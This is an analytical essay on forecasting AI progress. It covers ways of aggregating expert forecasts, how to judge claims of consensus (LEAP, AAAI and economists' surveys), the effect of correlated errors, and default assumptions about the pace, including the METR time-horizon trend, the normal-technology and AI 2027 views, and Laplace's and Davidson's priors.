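Discussion also affects which rule an analyst should use. The revised credences have a median of 12%, a mean of 18% and a log-odds average of 16%, so the choice between those rules now matters much less. Extremising by a factor of 2 still gives 3%, but it is much harder to justify because it was meant to allow for evidence the forecasters hadn't shared, and they have now shared some of it.

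Superforecasters and subject experts did not converge in their AI forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which suggests that private information explained little of their disagreement. An average of the two groups' answers would represent a view that few participants held.

### Tests of the rules

Hanea and colleagues compared many aggregation rules on three sets of forecasts, one about whether published research claims would hold up and two from a US intelligence forecasting programme. They had few seed questions, so they weighted people by signs of good judgement, such as the quality of their reasoning, prior knowledge and willingness to change their minds. Most of the rules performed about equally well, and most beat both the simple average and the median. Some weighting therefore seems to help, but the choice between sensible weights rarely matters much.

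Cooke's model has also been tested extensively. In 2021 Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi analysed answers from 530 experts to 580 seed questions in the experts' own fields. Their baseline was the average of the experts' middle estimates. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on the baseline by 46%, and weighting the distributions by performance improved on it by 65%. Much of the gain therefore came from using the full distributions, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights also have an unfair advantage when they are tested on the same questions used to set them. Hanea and colleagues report that performance weights still do better than equal weights in studies that use separate questions for setting and testing them, at least when experts are estimating quantities.

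Atanasov and colleagues studied whether to use a large group or a small, select one, using data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They defined elite forecasters as the top 2% in a season and compared them with groups about three times as large drawn from everyone else. The elite groups were clearly more accurate.

Elite forecasters were also more accurate than ordinary forecasters, both when they stated probabilities and when they traded in a prediction market. People in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 30%. Markets and statistically combined probabilities were about equally accurate, with a much smaller difference between them than between elite and ordinary forecasters.

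The design of a market can still matter. In a separate trial with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, markets in which a computer program was always ready to trade beat markets in which people could trade only with each other, especially when few people were trading. Earlier research by the same group found that markets without such a program did worse than teams of forecasters when the outcome was months away, and caught up only in the last few weeks. Questions about HLMI are decades from an answer, so their market prices deserve particular caution.

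Atanasov and colleagues also report that combined probabilities become more accurate when analysts use only recent forecasts, give more weight to accurate forecasters and extremise the result, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. Using only recent forecasts would have helped with LEAP's 2026 question about time horizons, because METR published a new record while the survey was open.

The other two techniques need a record of similar questions with known answers. The tournament organisers could tune their rules on three seasons of results before testing them on a fourth. Forecasts of full automation have no such results yet, so no extremising factor has been tested for that question. For such long-range forecasts, the equal-weight mean and the median are easier to defend, and publishing both shows how much the choice between them matters.

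### What to publish with a combined forecast

Anyone who publishes a combined forecast should state the rule they used and what they combined. "The experts' average date" could mean the mean of the dates people gave, or the date when the mean probability reaches 50%. For ESPAI's question about full automation, the mean of the dates is hundreds of thousands of years away, while the mean probability reaches 50% in 2116. If they extremised or weighted the forecasts, they should also give the exact factor, the reason for it, and the result without it.

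Readers need to know which answers the analysts removed or changed. In 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded about 1,360 of 17,793 milestone answers, or just under 8%. Most of these were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. In 2022 the analysts replaced "never" with the latest year any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they replaced it with 100,000,000 years. The change makes almost no difference to the mean probability in 2050, but it would completely change a mean date.

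The organisers should report the spread of individual answers and say whether a range shows one person's uncertainty, disagreement between people or the margin of error in the average. They should also say whether people saw each other's answers before finalising their own, since agreement means less if they did. If a single 50% date is likely to become the headline, Adamczewski suggests giving two points instead. For the merged 2023 data, he would say that experts think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20%) but probable by 2103 (80%).

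Publishing the anonymous individual answers is the best safeguard, because other people can then combine them using a different rule. Grace and colleagues did this for ESPAI, and Adamczewski released the code for his reanalysis. Anyone who prefers the mean to his median, or wants to treat HLMI and full automation separately, can recalculate the dates.

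## Judging whether the slow view is a consensus

Publishing the individual answers also lets readers check whether the forecasters agree, which a median can't show. A journalist could write "experts expect slow progress" about a nearly unanimous panel, or about one in which 51% expect slow progress and 49% expect fast progress.

### What a claim of consensus requires

Anyone who claims a consensus should name the population, since "experts" might mean conference authors, economists or the staff of AI companies. They should also state the proposition precisely enough that everyone who accepts it means the same thing. "AI progress will be slow" is too vague because "slow" has several meanings. A large share of the population must then accept the proposition. If the forecasters gave numbers, those numbers should be close together, because people who give an event a 51% chance and a 99% chance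 both think it more likely than not but would plan for it very differently. Finally, the forecasters should have reached their answers at least partly independently. If 200 people all took their view from one essay, their agreement provides little evidence beyond the essay itself.

Philosophers disagree about what share of experts must agree for there to be a consensus. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports that Aviezer Tucker requires complete agreement. Miller thinks this is too strict, because somebody in a large scientific community will always dissent. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet there is plainly a consensus that it does. He looks instead for a view that institutions have adopted and for dissent that has become marginal. No forecast of AI's pace comes close to meeting that standard, so anyone judging a survey needs a weaker one,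 such as agreement among three-quarters of respondents. They should choose it before looking at the answers.

The answers to one LEAP question, for example, had a clear median but no consensus. The question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%.

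A hypothetical second panel could have the same median as LEAP, but with the middle half of its answers between 55% and 65%. The headline "experts think AI will probably help to solve a great mathematical problem" would fit both panels. A policymaker who phoned a random member of the hypothetical panel would usually hear an answer close to the median. A LEAP member might instead tell her that such help was very likely or that it was unlikely, and between a quarter and a half of LEAP's members would put the chance at 50% or lower.

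### The company leaders' dates

Murphy and colleagues collected these forecasts from the heads of AI companies:

| Speaker | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and almost certain to exceed that of all humans combined by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
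| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably arrives during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI in perhaps five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

Murphy and colleagues give a window of 2026 to 2029 for the leaders' forecasts, which fits Amodei and Altman but not Hassabis, whose forecast runs from 2030 to 2035. Anyone who claims that experts are "slower than the leaders" should therefore specify which leaders.

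LEAP's first three rounds didn't ask for the date of AGI, and Murphy and colleagues accept that they can't compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions. The nearest match is the rapid scenario for the end of 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose it, which is a share of votes rather than a probability. The middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%, so at least three-quarters of the panel expected only a minority to choose it. This result has a clear population and proposition, a large share in agreement and a fairly narrow range.

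The experts' forecasts for office work support the same conclusion. In August 2025 Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the forecasts ran from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. Nearly everyone in that range would reject Musk's prediction, but they disagree about whether office employment will grow at all.

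This is good evidence that the panel agreed in 2025 that the most aggressive company forecasts were too early. Both this and LEAP's 2026 dates for AGI support "slow" in the sense of a later date. This doesn't support the claim that experts expect AI to remain only modestly capable, because the experts expected just 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario.

The experts' written reasons show less agreement than their median forecasts suggest. One panellist didn't think the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress in the next five. Another thought the same period had been "qualitatively immense" and could lead to highly autonomous systems by 2030. One expert wrote, "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged," while another believed there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI".

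### A consensus about economic growth

Experts agree more closely about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI-company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

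The organisers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 company staff and 25 policy researchers, plus 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They had invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of the 69 came from that group. For most of the analysis they combined company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts", which makes it hard to see what the company staff thought.

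These are the median forecasts of average annual GDP growth over the five years before each date. Annual growth averaged about 2.4% over the most recent five years.

| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 if progress is rapid | 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
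| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The 2030 medians are almost identical, and the middle half of the economists' answers ran from 2.0% to 3.0%. These forecasts are much closer to a consensus than LEAP's forecasts about mathematics. Whether they are slow depends on the comparison. They are very slow compared with the theoretical literature on explosive growth, some of which discusses rates of around 30% a year. But the economists' 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were close to 2%.

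The economists agreed that AI's effects would be slow, but not that its capabilities would be. On average, they gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid, so more than 60% of their probability went to futures in which AI is at least an effective collaborator. Their median growth forecasts under the three scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which matches their direct forecast. Even an economist certain of rapid progress would typically forecast growth of only 3.3%.

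A difference of one percentage point in annual growth still matters if it lasts. Karger and colleagues calculate that the rapid scenario would leave the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than the economists' main forecast. In that scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 55%, and the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households to rise from about 71% in 2023 to 80%.

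The economists were also less certain when they assumed rapid progress. Their typical range for growth in 2050, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was 1% to 7%. A policymaker who plans only for the agreed 2.5% would be unprepared for much of what these economists consider possible.

Karger and colleagues examined whether economists disagree mostly about AI or mostly about economics. They found that disagreement about what happens within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance in forecasts of 2030 growth, and disagreement about which scenario will occur for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. Tom Cunningham had argued instead that people differ about the economy because they differ about how capable AI will become.

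The economists disagree widely about capability, so the 0.3% should not be read as agreement about it. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts because they think capability has little effect on growth. Someone who moves 43 points of probability from the moderate scenario to the slow one lowers her forecast by only 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.26 percentage points. Karger and colleagues add that two people who assumed "rapid progress" may have pictured different AI systems, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI.

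Respondents may also have answered near 2.5% because the survey prominently displayed past growth rates. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have stayed too close to those rates. If so, displaying them produced part of the agreement. The study also isn't an independent check on LEAP, since several of LEAP's organisers worked on it and used similar scenarios.

### Three-quarters of researchers and a missing date

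People who claim a consensus on slow progress often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey is part of the society's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Francesca Rossi, the society's outgoing president, led the report, which covers 17 topics (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025).

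In the survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. In a post on the forum LessWrong, van der Weij gives the sample as 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. The 76% would be about 361 people if everyone in the sample answered this question, but some may have skipped it.

Press accounts changed the proposition about scaling up current approaches. TechSpot reported doubts about adding computing power and data to current models, which is a narrower proposition. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, limited it to language models. Ukrainska Pravda's *Researchers warn* put the claim that AGI is "still a long way off" in its headline, which turns an opinion about methods into a forecast of timing.

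A researcher can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still expect it soon. Suppose she gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035 and, if scaling fails, gives a new method a 50% chance of producing it by then. Her overall probability of AGI by 2035 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. She belongs to the sceptical 76%, yet her forecast is close to Hassabis's. A colleague who thinks scaling will probably work, but only after 30 years of building power stations and chip factories, belongs to the other 24% and expects AGI much later.

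It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Some respondents may have meant only larger versions of the systems they knew, while others may have included new training methods that use the same basic design. They answered before the report appeared in March 2025, so they hadn't seen the systems that reached time horizons of 12 and 16 hours in 2026. Most respondents doubted one route to AGI at that time, but the survey doesn't measure how fast they expected progress to be, because AAAI didn't ask when they expected AGI by any route.

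### Why 300 forecasters may be worth three

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgments. But AI forecasters read many of the same papers, look at the same benchmark charts and argue with each other online. If a chart misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others in the same direction, so a consensus may be weaker evidence than the size of the panel suggests.

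The damage is easy to calculate. Suppose there are *n* forecasters, each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average forecast's error is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For *m* independent forecasters it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 300 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 300/90.7, or about 3.3. Inviting more people hardly helps:

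| Correlation between errors | 30 forecasters | 300 forecasters | 3,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 75 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However large a panel is, its effective number of independent forecasters can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Thirty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 therefore count as more than twice as many independent forecasters as 3,000 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

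Suppose individual forecasts of a date typically miss by ten years. The average of 300 forecasts would typically miss by about seven months if their errors were independent, but by five and a half years if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. A survey's published margin of error usually doesn't include the error that forecasters share, because it is calculated from the spread of the answers, and an error that moves every answer by the same amount doesn't change the spread.

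Majority votes have the same problem. Miller discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups whose members are each more likely to be right than wrong. If 301 people each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. With three such people, the figure is about 65%. Miller objects that it is unclear when the theorem's assumptions hold in real cases.

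The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Estimating the real correlation would require many questions with known answers, and nobody has those for forecasts about the 2040s. The real correlation could be lower on a panel as mixed as LEAP, or considerably higher on questions where everyone relies on the same trend.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders can infer that experts know something from their agreement when knowledge is the best explanation for it. This requires ruling out other explanations. The experts may be right by luck, share a bias, have only misleading evidence, or have agreed for strategic reasons. Miller's example of strategic agreement is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on radiation, in which leading geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that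 physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

LEAP is fairly safe from strategic agreement because panellists answer individually and the organisers reward accuracy. But the organisers plan to let panellists compare their forecasts with other people's, which will make later rounds less independent than the first.

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a group's agreement. The experts should share standards of evidence and use their terms in the same way. Their view should rest on several kinds of evidence that seem to agree. And they should be socially diverse, so that no common interest or ideology explains why they all hold that view. A group can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

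The slow view meets only some of these conditions. LEAP's experts read the years since ChatGPT in opposite ways, which suggests that they don't share standards of evidence. Steve Fuller calls agreement among surveyed people "accidental", because they may understand the question differently and a new wording may change how many agree. ESPAI's respondents, for example, gave very different dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour.

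The evidence for slow economic effects is more varied. Economists in Karger and colleagues' study cited the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity, as well as ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These reasons to expect modest growth are partly separate, so they wouldn't all fail if one were wrong.

LEAP also does fairly well on diversity. Murphy and colleagues compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found a significant difference in only 32 cases, or 7.8%, when chance would produce about 5%. A bias peculiar to one profession is therefore unlikely to explain the medians. But the groups are small, which makes real differences hard to detect, and they include few frontier-company staff.

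A defender of the consensus could fairly object to treating shared evidence as a fault, because experts may share evidence when it is good. Astronomers who predict the next solar eclipse all use the same laws and nearly the same measurements, and nobody trusts them less for it. The effective number of forecasters depends on how closely their errors are correlated, not on how large those errors are. If the evidence is excellent, every forecaster's error is tiny, and it hardly matters whether the effective number is three or 300.

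An eclipse forecast is trustworthy because astronomers' methods have correctly predicted a great many eclipses, and the number of people who accept it adds very little. Nobody has yet tested a method of forecasting AI several decades ahead, so agreement on such a forecast doesn't give it the same authority.

Evidence can also look more varied than it is. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer, supported by studies of populations, living organisms and cells. If tobacco companies paid for all the studies, the conclusion could easily be false. He therefore wants social diversity as well as good evidence. Jacob Stegenga disagrees. He thinks sufficiently rigorous methods of assessing evidence are enough without social diversity. That may be true in medicine, but AI forecasters have no agreed method for turning benchmark scores and economic history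 into a date, so social diversity is a useful additional check.

One way to judge shared evidence is to ask what would make everyone who relies on it wrong together. If AI sped up its own adoption, the economists' comparisons with electricity, cars and computers would all mislead in the same direction, and the three analogies would then count as little more than one piece of evidence. Similarly, if a hundred forecasters who expect fast progress all extend the same METR trend, they will all be wrong if that trend changes.

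## Arguing for a default assumption about the pace

When experts disagree, or agree only because they rely on the same evidence, people often fall back on a default assumption, a forecast they keep until specific evidence persuades them to change it. Two examples are that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and that the measured trends will continue.

### What a default does in an argument

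A default assumption determines who has to produce evidence. Suppose a ministry assumes that AI won't be able to do most office work by 2035. An official who wants to start retraining clerks must show why AI will be different from earlier technologies. If the ministry instead assumes that current trends will continue, an official who wants to wait must show why they will stop. In either case, the ministry keeps its default if the official can't prove the point.

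We can also treat a default as a starting credence. Suppose one person gives a claim a 10% probability and another gives it 50%, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. They should move to 25% and 75%. If the ratio were 100 instead of three, they should move to 92% and 99%, and their starting points would hardly matter. Defaults therefore matter most when evidence is weak, as it is for AI forecasts several decades ahead.

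A default for planning doesn't have to be the most likely outcome. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is such a bad mistake, not because most defendants are innocent. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should plan for early AGI as they plan for a conflict over Taiwan, even if they think early AGI is improbable. Someone can therefore accept that advice and still expect slow progress.

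### Three versions of "nothing unusual will happen"

People often defend a default by saying that it only assumes nothing unusual will happen. That could mean that AI stays as capable as it is now, that it improves by the same amount each year, or that it improves by the same percentage each year. Suppose the best system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, rose from one hour to four hours over the past year:

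| What stays constant | Time horizon three years from now |
|---|---|
| The level | 4 hours |
| The rate (3 more hours each year) | 13 hours |
| The growth rate (fourfold each year) | 256 hours |

The last figure is more than six working weeks.

The choice matters much less for slower-growing quantities. An economy of 100 that grows by 2.4% a year reaches 177 after 24 years, while one that adds 2.4 each year reaches 158. Economists usually assume a roughly constant growth rate, and nobody thinks this is radical. Someone who assumes a constant growth rate for the economy but a constant level for AI needs a reason for the difference. A good reason may be that economic growth has a much longer record than METR's time horizons, which go back only to 2019.

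### The case for a slow default

The best-known case for a slow default is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the essay's argument that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that a long chain of causes links a new capability to its effects.

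*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new AI capability to people's adaptation to it into four stages. Narayanan's slides of the same title use software as an example. A language model is a new capability, which a company turns into a product such as an AI code editor. Individuals then start building simple apps with it, and eventually people adapt more deeply, for example by using highly personalised software. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Habits usually change slowly but predictably, while legal and organisational reform is much less predictable. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

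Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They told readers not to treat the disappointing release of GPT-5 as evidence for their view, or a future breakthrough as evidence against it. They don't think self-improving AI would remove the main obstacles, because those obstacles lie outside the AI system. But they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

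Other arguments for a slow default concern capability. One is AI's history of failed predictions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes the field's reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises. But the record is mixed. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published the forecast "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say those about its social impacts mostly pointed in the wrong direction. His record therefore supports assuming slow social effects better than it supports assuming slow gains in capability.

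Another argument is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it. In another study, experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster when it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. Both studies predate the systems of 2026, so the gap between benchmarks and work may have changed.

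AI may also run short of inputs such as chips, energy and training data, but this is a better argument for a slowdown in the 2030s than in the next few years. Forecasts in the safety report suggest that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. Training methods could also become two to six times more efficient each year. Over four years, those gains alone would be equivalent to having between 16 and about 1,300 times more computing power.

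### What the critics reply

These arguments depend heavily on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. A forecaster who groups AI with electricity would expect its effects to take decades, while one who groups it with smartphone apps might expect them to take a few years.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and then to the conclusion that AI is normal. Effects could be gradual at first and then speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor say they only recommend treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological.

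This defence makes the claim easier to accept but less useful as a forecast. AI can't transform offices until offices use it, but that is true whether they take three years or forty. The timing has to come from the historical comparisons, which the critics dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow diffusion and strict speed limits on progress.

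In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a reason to doubt the comparisons. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. Companies had to hire technicians and buy specialist software, but a sufficiently capable AI could do its own installation, security and staff training. Alexander also says that early AI has spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way. Regulation is the best counterargument, and he thinks it accounts for almost all the chance that diffusion takes more than ten years.

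His own forecasts are less extreme than the debate suggests. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. Adding the two medians gives a date of about 2044, although medians don't add exactly. This is slow compared with what company leaders say about jobs. But his median gap between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is only four years, so he expects the smarter AI to arrive before AGI has finished spreading.

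### The case for a fast default

Those who favor fast progress as the default assumption start from measured trends. Alexander thinks AI is in one sense already clever enough for most office work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but that it lacks reliability, awareness of its situation and the ability to pursue a task for long. He takes METR's time horizons as evidence that these weaknesses are shrinking exponentially.

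In May 2026 the longest measured time horizon at 80% success was 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so reaching it would take log₂ 54 ≈ 5.8 doublings. If the trend continues, that would take 23 months, until spring 2028, with a doubling time of four months, or 40 months, until autumn 2029, with a doubling time of seven.

The starting point matters too. The same model had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success. On the other hand, someone who thinks real work is much harder than METR's tidy tasks might divide the 80% figure by ten:

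| Starting point in May 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.4 | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 5.8 | spring 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| 0.31 hours (80%, divided by ten) | 9.1 | spring 2029 | summer 2031 |

Even a tenfold discount delays the date by only one to two years. Showing that benchmarks exaggerate AI's present abilities is therefore not enough to defend a default assumption that capability will progress slowly. Critics also need to show that progress is slower on real work than on benchmarks, or that the trend will slow. If the doubling time lengthened to 14 months, even the undiscounted 80% horizon wouldn't reach a working month until early 2033.

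There are good reasons to distrust the calculation. It extends the trend to tasks about ten times as long as the longest METR can reliably measure with its existing set. Later doublings may be harder than earlier ones, and spending on computing power can't keep multiplying forever. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is unclear how far improvements will carry over to work with little training data and no easy way to judge success. A month-long horizon in 2028 would therefore be strong evidence of what AI can do in software engineering, but much weaker evidence of whether it could run a hospital.

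### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also steepen if AI does more of the work of improving AI. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects alone. The researchers disagreed about what would follow, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies.

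These interviews explain the reasoning well but don't measure how common it is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 through literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had thought hard about the subject were therefore much more likely to take part than a typical AI researcher.

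How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on whether it can automate the last part of the work. If AI does half the work instantly and the other half takes as long as before, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90% instantly, research goes ten times as fast. The speedup is 1/(1 − share automated), so it is limited as long as any slow work remains. Narayanan and Kapoor think some will remain, because AI developers need feedback from the real world. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could automate the whole process.

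Evidence of some acceleration therefore doesn't settle the argument. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had up to October 2025 fits the AI Futures Project's story, but it would also fit a world in which AI does half of the research and then gets stuck. A post on the blog Second Thoughts notes that the AI Futures Project itself estimated that AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for that point.

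### Where the two camps agree

In late 2025 the two camps set out what they agreed on, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their main agreement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both camps think AI will be a normal technology until roughly when strong AGI arrives. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

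At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. Their medians had been two to four years earlier when *AI 2027* came out, and the AI Futures Project has since moved back towards shorter timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The two camps nevertheless made similar forecasts for the near future. They thought AI might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But none of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They all expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. At a workshop in July 2025, several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

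This agreement makes it hard to test the defaults against each other before 2029. Both sides think benchmark scores exaggerate AI's usefulness and disagree only about how much. A high score is therefore evidence for a fast default only if the benchmark resembles the work in question. The AI Futures Project thinks some benchmarks of AI research do. The choice of default still matters now, because a medical student who starts training in 2026 will do most of her work after 2030.

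Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle position, because the two views rest on different accounts of cause and effect and a mixture may be inconsistent. But someone can be unsure which account is right without combining them. Suppose a forecaster thinks the normal-technology view is 70% likely to be right and the other view 30%. If she puts the chance of strong AGI by 2035 at 2% under the first view and 60% under the second, her overall estimate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 19%.

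### Laplace's rule

Another approach is to ignore how AI works and ask how long people have tried to build AGI without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such problems. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially treats every chance between 0% and 100% as equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is:

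*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. If we start counting then, there are 70 failures by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 14/85, or about 16%. But we could start in 2012, when deep learning, the method behind today's systems, began its rapid rise. That leaves 14 failures and gives a chance of 14/29, or about 48%. Both starting points are reasonable, so the rule doesn't provide a neutral default.

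Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, identifies a more basic fault. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Nobody should have been that confident in 1956, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. Trial length matters less as failures accumulate. With monthly trials since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2040 is still about 17%.

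### Davidson's repair

Davidson's framework lets the forecaster choose four inputs: the year to start counting trials, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the last input with a forecaster who starts with a 1 in 100 chance of success and then sees 100 failures. On Davidson's preferred setting, her estimate falls to 1 in 200, but if she was much more confident in her initial estimate, it might fall only to 1 in 110.

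If the first-trial chance is 1/*N*, Davidson's preferred setting changes Laplace's formula to:

*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. These are the chances of AGI by the end of 2040 for other values:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 16% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 4% |
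| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

The starting year now makes little difference, but the first-trial chance matters a great deal. Davidson prefers values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. (Epoch AI's summary gives his best guess as 4%, which is actually his resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

To choose this number, Davidson considers several reference classes. One is a list of 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Taken alone, that list suggests a first-year chance of about 1 in 76 and a 9% chance of AGI by 2040. But it includes only completed projects, so it probably makes success look too easy. Davidson calls all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

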